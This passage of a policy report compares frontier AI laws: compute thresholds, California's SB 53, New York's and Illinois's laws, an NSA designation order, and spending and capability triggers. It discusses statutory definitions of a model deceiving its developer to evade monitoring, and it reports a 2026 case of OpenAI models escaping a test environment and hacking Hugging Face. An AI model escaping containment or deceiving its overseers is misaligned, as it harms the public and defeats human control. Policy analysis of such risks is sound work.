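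They also suggest that the regulator could investigate when a model scores much better on tests than its declared compute would predict. Distillation and reasoning training make this method less reliable, because they produce models that score better than predicted even when the developer has reported its compute honestly. Cloud companies' billing records would be more independent evidence, but the legal basis for demanding them is unclear, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Some developers also own the data centres they train in, so the records would come from the same company as the declaration.

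## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three US states adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's executive order after the order was revoked. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, New York the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026. Each law uses an exact number to determine whether it applies but states most of its duties in general terms. Developers can therefore tell from their own records whether a law applies, but they must decide for themselves much of what it requires.

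Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and has a few basic duties. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
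| Test for heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports, yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
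| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties |
| Who can change the trigger | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | The legislature | The legislature |

The New York figures are those in the amended act, whose terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it. The Illinois dates come from a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

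According to Mondaq, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in these states can use, wherever the developer is based, and that includes every major developer. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere they operate. In that case, California's 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents will matter less than the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws.

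### The trigger and the revenue test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts both integer and floating-point operations toward its compute threshold. It adds the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original training run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by calling its post-training a separate run, as the federal proposal of 2024 might have allowed. The act doesn't mention synthetic data or the training of teacher models, which the European Commission's guidelines cover.

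The definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer also leave a gap. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to pass the threshold. Suppose one company releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another company adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The resulting model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, which makes it a frontier model. But on a literal reading, neither company has used enough to be a frontier developer, so nobody has any duties. In the EU, the first company alone would have been far above the threshold there.

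The revenue test protects small companies. New York's original bill, according to PYMNTS, was meant for companies that spend at least $100 million on training, but IBM and Meta argued that it would burden small developers. Revenue is easier to check than training costs because it appears in a company's accounts. A revenue threshold also goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. At 3% inflation, $500 million loses about a quarter of its value in ten years, while the compute needed for a given capability may fall by two thirds in one year.

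Revenue shows what a company can afford but doesn't measure its models' capabilities. A startup could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and have no sales. It would have to publish a list of the model's languages and intended uses, but not a safety framework. Even if its revenue reached $2 billion in 2027, the heavier duties wouldn't begin until January 2028, because the test uses the previous year's revenue.

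Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a more common objection, that the trigger misses smaller, efficiently trained models. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, what it does about such a model, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The law lets the developer decide how to address each topic. A California Assembly committee analysis notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

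The company must then follow its own framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. It has to review the framework every year and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So it can drop a commitment it finds too expensive before explaining why. It also has a reason to promise little from the start, because the state can punish it for breaking an ambitious commitment but not for leaving one out.

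A frontier developer must publish a short report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The act doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as one.

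Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This duty covers models that may never be released to the public, which a rule based on release would miss. The summaries are confidential and are due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of "another reasonable schedule".

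The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the smallest revenue a large developer can have. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides a serious incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, present the law's flexibility as an advantage, since companies can fill in the requirements as they work out best practices. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) counters that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism seems right for the law as it stands, since even if a company's written framework were excellent, officials would have no routine way to find out whether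 engineers followed it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* raises the opposite concern, that detailed reports could expose trade secrets and be expensive to prepare. The act lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. This reduces much of the risk to trade secrets but makes the published documents harder for outsiders to check.

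### Catastrophic risk and the incidents that count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its consequences. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
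- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

This definition doesn't depend on how the model works. Fifty deaths will be as serious in 2036 as in 2026, so this part of the law could last for decades with no change except for inflation. The definition excludes some gradual harm. If a model committed a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit.

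The compute threshold also limits the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only risks from "a frontier model". Under the main part of the act, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore doesn't count as posing a catastrophic risk, whatever it can do. The chapter on whistleblowers uses the broader term "foundation model", so an employee of a frontier developer can safely report dangers from its smaller models too.

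Incident reports depend on a second definition, and it has caused more trouble. A "critical safety incident" is one of four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

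Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft to California until someone was hurt.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under the deception clause, but that would depend on what the models did to get past its monitoring and on what the test was designed to provoke. The law should clearly require companies to report an incident this serious. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter rules want a lower bar so that the law covers such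 attacks.

The deadline is also inexact. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but the act doesn't define that term, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* points out. If a log records an escape on 1 March, an engineer reads the log on 20 March, and managers conclude on 10 April that the escape was a critical incident, the report could be due on 16 March, 4 April or 25 April. Illinois is more precise because its 72 hours begin when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which in this example probably means 20 March.

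### Yearly advice on the trigger

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It submits its recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to adopt them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that earlier drafts let the attorney general change these definitions directly, but legislators removed that power.

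A fixed date improves on the EU's Article 51, which sets none. But the department must aim to keep the definition on models "at the frontier", so it will probably advise raising the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, which favours compute over tests of what a finished model can do.

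Legislators expected the trigger to go out of date first and provided for a yearly review of it, but the review doesn't cover the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. Within seven months of the act taking effect, the Hugging Face attack had exposed a problem with the incident definition, which nobody had a standing duty to review.

Adopting the department's advice will take time as well. By default, a law that California passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, according to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast transcript. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer could by then match a model of 10^26 operations from September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, with about:

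10^26 ÷ 3^2.25 ≈ 8.4 × 10^24

That is below even the EU's threshold.

California had considered letting an agency set the compute threshold. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure by regulation. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, a new board would have had to approve the regulations. If the agency had set no figure, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26.

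SB 1047 would also have imposed much stricter duties. It would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Lawfare reports that he considered the bill a blanket restriction, out of step with the pace of technological change. In his veto message he also objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure and adds a revenue test that limits the heavier duties to fewer developers.

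An agency could have changed the figure within months, but it might also have kept the same figure, as the European Commission has done with 10^25. SB 1047 would at least have required a decision by a set date.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to have their models' risks and safeguards independently audited, every year from 2028. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and give the full report to the attorney general or the state's emergency management agency on request. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

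The audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are detailed rules that the profession developed over decades. AI auditors have nothing comparable yet. Two competent auditors could examine the same model in 2028, one by reading the developer's records and the other by spending months trying to make the model misbehave, and both could plausibly claim to have followed best practice.

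In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027. Audits begin in Illinois one month later. Illinois auditors wouldn't have to follow California's criteria, but they may have little other guidance.

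Illinois required audits before there were standards for them, which created demand for both. The law's general wording lets auditors adopt better methods without amending the law. But the first few years of audits may not mean much, and they could even mislead people if a company advertises a clean report from a superficial examination.

The ban on financial interests also leaves a subtler conflict of interest, because auditors hope developers will hire them again. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

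### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, describes the problem the act was meant to ease. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. The act lets companies design their own safeguards and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The title *Trust but Verify* comes from a principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for Newsom after his veto.

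By that standard, the first year was disappointing. In February 2026 California's Office of Emergency Services still had no official reporting system, only contact details on its website. Its first yearly report on incidents will contain only anonymised and combined figures, and isn't due until January 2027, when the attorney general's first report on whistleblowers is also due. Most of what the public learned about AI incidents in 2026 came from company disclosures, outside investigators and the press.

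Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still consider the act a critical first step. They want California to build up its capacity to test models, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of developing their successors. They know the subject well, but not all of them are disinterested, since one has moved to Anthropic and another to the office that receives the incident reports.

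*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, defends their basic approach, mandatory transparency, as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. What happened in 2026 only partly supports this view. The laws' general duties didn't become outdated during the year, but the most specific duty, to report certain incidents, was too narrow to clearly cover the events that alarmed people most.

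On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) gives the same legal basis, and neither article mentions a claim under SB 53. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. The court has not yet decided whether these laws apply to the attack.

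### California's proposals of November 2026

Two days later Newsom released recommendations from the Government Operations Agency and four outside experts. The recommendations would replace much of what SB 53 leaves to the companies, and bring back outside audits and emergency shutdowns, two ideas from the bill he had vetoed.

| Subject | SB 53 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company writes its own | The state sets a minimum |
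| Verification | No routine checks | Continuing oversight by evaluators that the state licenses |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, mostly after harm | Within 48 hours for most incidents, including any loss of control |
| Shutdown | No requirement | A tested plan; the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| AI used for AI research | No specific duty | Reports on how much compute it uses; the state can set a cap |

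The panel also suggested that officials might assign evaluators to companies, which would reduce the pressure Saurous described. The California governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) contrasts the plan with the federal government's voluntary approach.

None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap on AI research when he welcomed the report. Legislators could avoid the wait until January 2028 by passing an urgency measure, which takes effect when signed but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. They could also pass a law in a special session, which needs only a simple majority, and it would take effect about three months after the session ends.

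The cap would be a new kind of compute rule. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could limit the share used by AI systems doing AI research. A percentage cap doesn't become outdated as chips get faster, but it lets the amount of research grow with a company's total compute. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, a 20% cap allows more than six times as much automated research after two years. A cap in FLOP would prevent that growth, but officials would have to set it without knowing how much research a given amount of compute will produce.

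Either version needs a definition of AI research, and Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work to avoid the cap. Even an honest company would find the boundary hard to draw. An AI system that fixes a bug in a data centre's software might be doing ordinary maintenance, but if the fix makes training 5% faster, the system has also helped develop the next model.

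## Triggers that name no compute figure

The AI Act, Biden's order and the state laws all use a threshold number of operations to decide who has duties. Lawmakers could instead let an official designate individual models, or they could base duties on how much a company spends or what a model can do in tests. More efficient training wouldn't by itself make designation or capability tests outdated, but it could let capable models fall below a spending threshold. Whichever trigger lawmakers choose, developers have to find out whether it applies to them, which is often harder than counting operations.

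### A threshold set by the director of the NSA

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company first gave it only to selected partners, who could use it to strengthen their defences. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. A model above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets that level after consulting other officials. The order doesn't specify who applies it to a particular model, but presumably the NSA does.

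Developers take part voluntarily. Under the framework that the agencies had to design, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it
- help choose those partners

The order contains no compute figure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it doesn't define "covered frontier model" either. Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still secret in mid-October, and the public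 didn't know which models it covered.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the NSA has designated any models. Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), names none, and the order doesn't require the NSA to publish a list. The European Commission can also designate individual models, but it must apply criteria from a public annex.

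Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and its score would no longer measure its abilities. That reason doesn't justify also hiding the general criteria or the number of designated models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that officials could widen or narrow the review without public notice.

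The review may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and in July the administration approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this de facto licensing, as does *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right.

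The order contains a clause stating that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the Center for American Progress sees the controls on Anthropic as a stark contradiction of that clause. There may be no legal contradiction, because the clause limits only what its section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department used its export control powers. But a developer deciding whether to show the government a new model will probably pay more attention to what happened to Anthropic than to the clause.

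The order's trigger doesn't depend on training methods, since a small, efficient model and a very large one take the same test. The NSA can also change the level without the three-to-six-month wait that the European Commission faces. However, a developer can't tell from its own records whether the trigger applies, so it has to ask, provide access and wait. Some developers may never ask, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major ones decline to take part. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model whose main danger is its knowledge of biology.

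### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want the law to cover large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample text would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

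They argue in part that training compute has become a poor proxy. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released early versions of its reasoning model o1, including a much smaller one called o1-mini. The small model beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took less compute than the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

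They also doubt that lawmakers can define training compute well. The European Commission has since dealt with some of their questions, such as whether synthetic data counts, but others are harder. For example, if a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, lawmakers would have to decide whether the design's origin should bring the new model under the law.

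Their best argument is that some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a new training method and use it to build its own models, or an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. A company might also have one model that is a skilled agent but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. Each could be fairly safe alone but unsafe when used together.

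Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. US regulators approve medicines one product at a time, because what a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug more dangerous. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI developers resemble banks because they keep changing and defending models that millions of people already use.

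A company-based law would also avoid the question of what counts as a new model, which California's SB 53 leaves to developers. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its models. Between reports, it would have to disclose decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

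The spending trigger works less well for a small company with a strong model. Suppose a startup spends $500 million a year, half of it on one training run. At 40% utilisation and Heim and Koessler's price of $1.80 per H100 hour, $250 million pays for about 2 × 10^26 operations. That is twice the threshold in the state laws, but the startup's spending is only half the trigger amount, so it has no duties under the sample text. Lawmakers could choose a lower figure. A spending test would at least cover a well-funded startup with no sales, which the states' revenue test does not.

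A spending figure also goes out of date when training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $37 million in three years, even if chips don't get cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies far behind the leaders, and admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate them. They maintain that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

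Another problem is that the law can cover a large company with no frontier model. A carmaker that spends $3 billion a year on self-driving software is probably exempt, because the sample text covers only work on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning comparable to a typical person's or better. But if the carmaker also spends $1.2 billion trying to build a general model for robots, and fails, the law applies. A duty to report dangerous new abilities would be a small burden, because the company would have few to report. A yearly outside audit would be harder to justify.

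The carmaker would first have to divide its engineers' salaries and its chips between general and narrow research. That boundary is about as unclear as the one around "AI research" in California's proposed cap. A company spending just over $1 billion could describe some of its research as product engineering. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a related trick, in which a developer splits its spending among several companies. They note that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one. Those tests would help regulators add up a corporate group's spending, but wouldn't help them decide which spending counts.

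They expect a company-based trigger to need far fewer revisions than a model-based one, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. This seems right, though budgets are growing quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold each year. At that rate, a company spending $100 million a year would pass $1 billion in about 20 months.

A simpler company-based arrangement already exists. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month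 and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The signatories are publicly known, so identifying them takes no effort. But the accord wouldn't cover a new company that overtook the six unless it chose to sign.

### Duties that begin with a test result

Since lawmakers care about what a model can do, they could make duties begin when a test shows that it has a dangerous ability. OpenAI uses such a trigger in its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model.

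The framework compares this help with the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, OpenAI could compare each model with the one before it, and a series of small improvements might never count as meaningful help, even if they added up to a great deal.

Nobody can test this ability directly, since that would mean asking novices to make a weapon. Evaluators use substitutes, such as difficult questions about laboratory work, or harmless experiments in which some participants have the model's help and others don't. These substitutes are usually easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably can't help with a weapon. A model that passes may or may not be dangerous, and the evaluators need a harder test to find out.

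Tests saturate when models score so high that the results no longer distinguish a worrying model from a harmless one. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a product that can use a web browser and a computer. The company said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A company can take such a precaution under its own policy, but a regulator that wanted to impose a duty might have to prove in court that the model had met the capability threshold.

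The result also depends on how evaluators run the test. Suppose a model breaks into a test computer in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95^*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts

A model with a 5% chance of succeeding at a task in one attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A law would therefore have to state how many attempts the model gets, or leave that to the evaluators. It would also have to specify which tools the model can use and how long it can reason. Test conditions that are realistic today might limit the model far too much in two years, when running a model a thousand times may cost very little.

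New training methods don't change the harm being tested for, so a definition like OpenAI's could last for many years. The tests need frequent replacement because models improve and published questions end up in training data. A lasting law would describe the ability and let a regulator choose the tests.

The timing is harder to fix. Dangerous abilities tend to appear during training, when Ball and Ramakrishnan think they are hardest to assess, and may not become clear until training ends. A developer can test copies of the model saved during training, but later post-training may add abilities those copies lacked. A duty to protect a model's weights from theft during training has to apply before the final result is known.

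A capability trigger would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring new duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful now, while the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. They would accept a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, but want lawmakers to be cautious. Requiring developers to test for such abilities would reduce the problem, but lawmakers would then need another trigger to decide which developers have to test.

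### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, address that last problem by proposing to use compute to choose which models to test, and then to base most of the safeguards on the test results. The main reasons for this order are cost and timing.

| Trigger | Who can tell in advance | Cost of finding out | Effect of new training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The developer, from its training plan | Very low | Models below the threshold become more capable |
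| NSA designation | Only the government, though a developer can ask during development | Up to 30 days of access, plus government testing | None on the trigger, but officials must update the tests |
| Research spending | The developer, from its budget | Low, unless it is unclear which research counts | Cheaper models escape |
| Capability test | Nobody until the model exists | Specialist testing of each model, repeated after major changes | None on the definition, but tests need replacing |

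A filter saves a lot of specialist work. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that developers will train about 32 new models above 10^25 operations in 2026. If a full evaluation takes ten specialists six weeks, evaluating all 32 would take 1,920 person-weeks, more than the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit could do in a year. If two people spent a week running standard tests on each model, and the unit fully evaluated only the ten most worrying, the work would take 664 person-weeks.

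If the filter misses a dangerous model, no later stage will catch it, so its threshold should be low and the duties it triggers light. The state laws are closer to the opposite. Their threshold of 10^26 is high, and the largest developers above it must publish a safety framework even if every test suggests that their models are harmless.

A low first threshold also weakens the objection that training compute is hard to define. If two reasonable methods put a model at 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25 operations, on either side of the threshold, and the only consequence is a standard test, the developer can run the test. Companies have used compute in a similar way. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so this filter partly accounted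 for efficiency gains, which fixed legal thresholds don't.

The case of o1-mini shows how much depends on where the filter is. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft research paper that put the model at about 100 billion parameters, though they caution that the figure could be wrong. If it is right, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token gives:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^14 tokens

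For o1-mini to reach the state threshold of 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI would have needed to train it on about 170 trillion tokens, roughly 11 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would have taken only about 17 trillion, which is quite possible. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore almost certainly have missed o1-mini, while one of 10^25 might have caught it. If training methods keep improving, future models of similar ability will fall below 10^25 as well.

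Lawmakers could cover some of these models by combining triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the law, and call it a sensible intermediate step. The company's duties could then include testing its smaller models. The compute threshold would cover a small company with a large model, and a spending threshold could cover a large company with only small models.

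A small company with a small but dangerous model would still escape both. The company might start with an open model that someone else trained and add a few weeks of reinforcement learning. An official with the power to designate models could bring the model under the rules, but would first have to learn that it existed, which might happen only after its release.

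## Technology-neutral and specified rules compared

An ordinary duty of care would cover even a small company with a small but dangerous model, but the company might not know in advance what the duty required. Legal scholars debated this trade-off long before anyone proposed a compute threshold, and their examples, such as car brakes, digital tapes and disability law, closely resemble the problems with AI.

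### When detail is worth its cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. Legislators or officials give a rule its content before people act, whereas a judge gives a standard, such as "drive carefully", much of its content afterwards, when applying it to a particular case. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to follow and enforce because everyone has to predict what a judge will decide. People are also more likely to comply with a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

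A detailed rule is therefore more likely to justify its higher initial cost when the same situation comes up often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a compute threshold costs $10 million in research and consultation, after which developers spend $10,000 per model checking whether it applies. A general duty to test "dangerous" models costs only $1 million to write, but developers then spend $500,000 per model on lawyers and experts. The threshold is cheaper overall from the 19th model onward. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 22 new models above 10^25 operations in 2025, so a threshold at that level would recover its extra cost within a year. With five models a year it would take almost four years, and most of the limits on AI chips didn't last that long. A real comparison would also depend on how many models the rule covers each year and how many years it lasts.

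A standard can apply to new technology without being revised. In 1928 two coal barges sank in a storm off the American coast. The tugs towing them had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. In the *T.J. Hooper* case, a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable, although no statute required radios and only one tug line supplied them. But the court did not rule until 1932, and an AI company could release many models in four years without knowing whether its precautions were adequate.

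Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, two things people often confuse. A rule set in advance can be simple or complicated, and so can the test a judge applies afterwards. A law can also use exact numbers without referring to a technology. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, gives exact figures for casualties and damage. But a developer can't count deaths in advance the way it can count computing operations.

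### What "technology-neutral" means

Supporters of technology neutrality want different things from it. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, points out that they use the term in several senses, and questions whether neutrality achieves what legislators want. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, distinguishes two benefits that people expect: fairness between technologies that do the same job, and durability, meaning that the law keeps working as technology changes.

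A compute threshold is reasonably fair across technologies. An operation counts the same on an Nvidia chip as on an AMD chip, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations applies to any design of general-purpose model. But the threshold is not durable, because the capability that 10^25 operations can produce changes every year.

To explain why drafting is difficult, Bennett Moses uses a law that requires anti-lock brakes in every car. Behind it is a chain of goals: cars should stop quickly in all weathers, so that there are fewer accidents, so that fewer people die. The AI Act's threshold has a similar chain behind it:

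1. The model took more than 10^25 operations to train.
2. It is probably as capable as the most advanced models.
3. It could therefore help someone cause serious harm.

Lawmakers could attach a duty to any of these statements. Wording further down the list is likely to last longer, but it is harder for a developer to tell whether it applies. Article 51 uses the second statement as its legal test and the first as a presumption, so it combines neutral and specified wording.

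Another option is a performance standard, which sets a result, such as a maximum stopping distance, and lets manufacturers choose how to achieve it. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) notes that US policy favours such standards where feasible, but that small companies can struggle to apply them because they have to guess which technology will produce the required result. Some regulations therefore add examples of technologies that comply. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act likewise lists inspections and network-delay checks as acceptable methods but allows others.

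A performance standard needs a result that officials can measure. They can measure a car's stopping distance on a test track, but they have no equally direct test of whether a model is dangerous, and they would still lack one if the compute figure were removed from the law.

There is also a case for naming the technology. Paul Ohm, a law professor, argued against technology-neutral surveillance laws in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). One argument for specific laws is that people can easily see when they no longer fit the technology. Bennett Moses gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote to compensate copyright owners for digital copying at a time when people copied onto digital tapes. When copying moved to the internet, the act plainly didn't cover most of it, and Congress could decide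 what to do. A neutral law might have applied to internet copying even though no legislator had considered whether it should.

The supercomputer controls give this argument only modest support. Congress shortened the waiting period and amended the inspection duty once the 2,000 MTOPS figure had become embarrassingly low. But in 2003 the House refused to repeal the provisions, even though ordinary processors had long exceeded the original figure. When a rule visibly fails, legislators have a reason to act, but they may still disagree about what to do.

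### What each rule fixed and what went wrong

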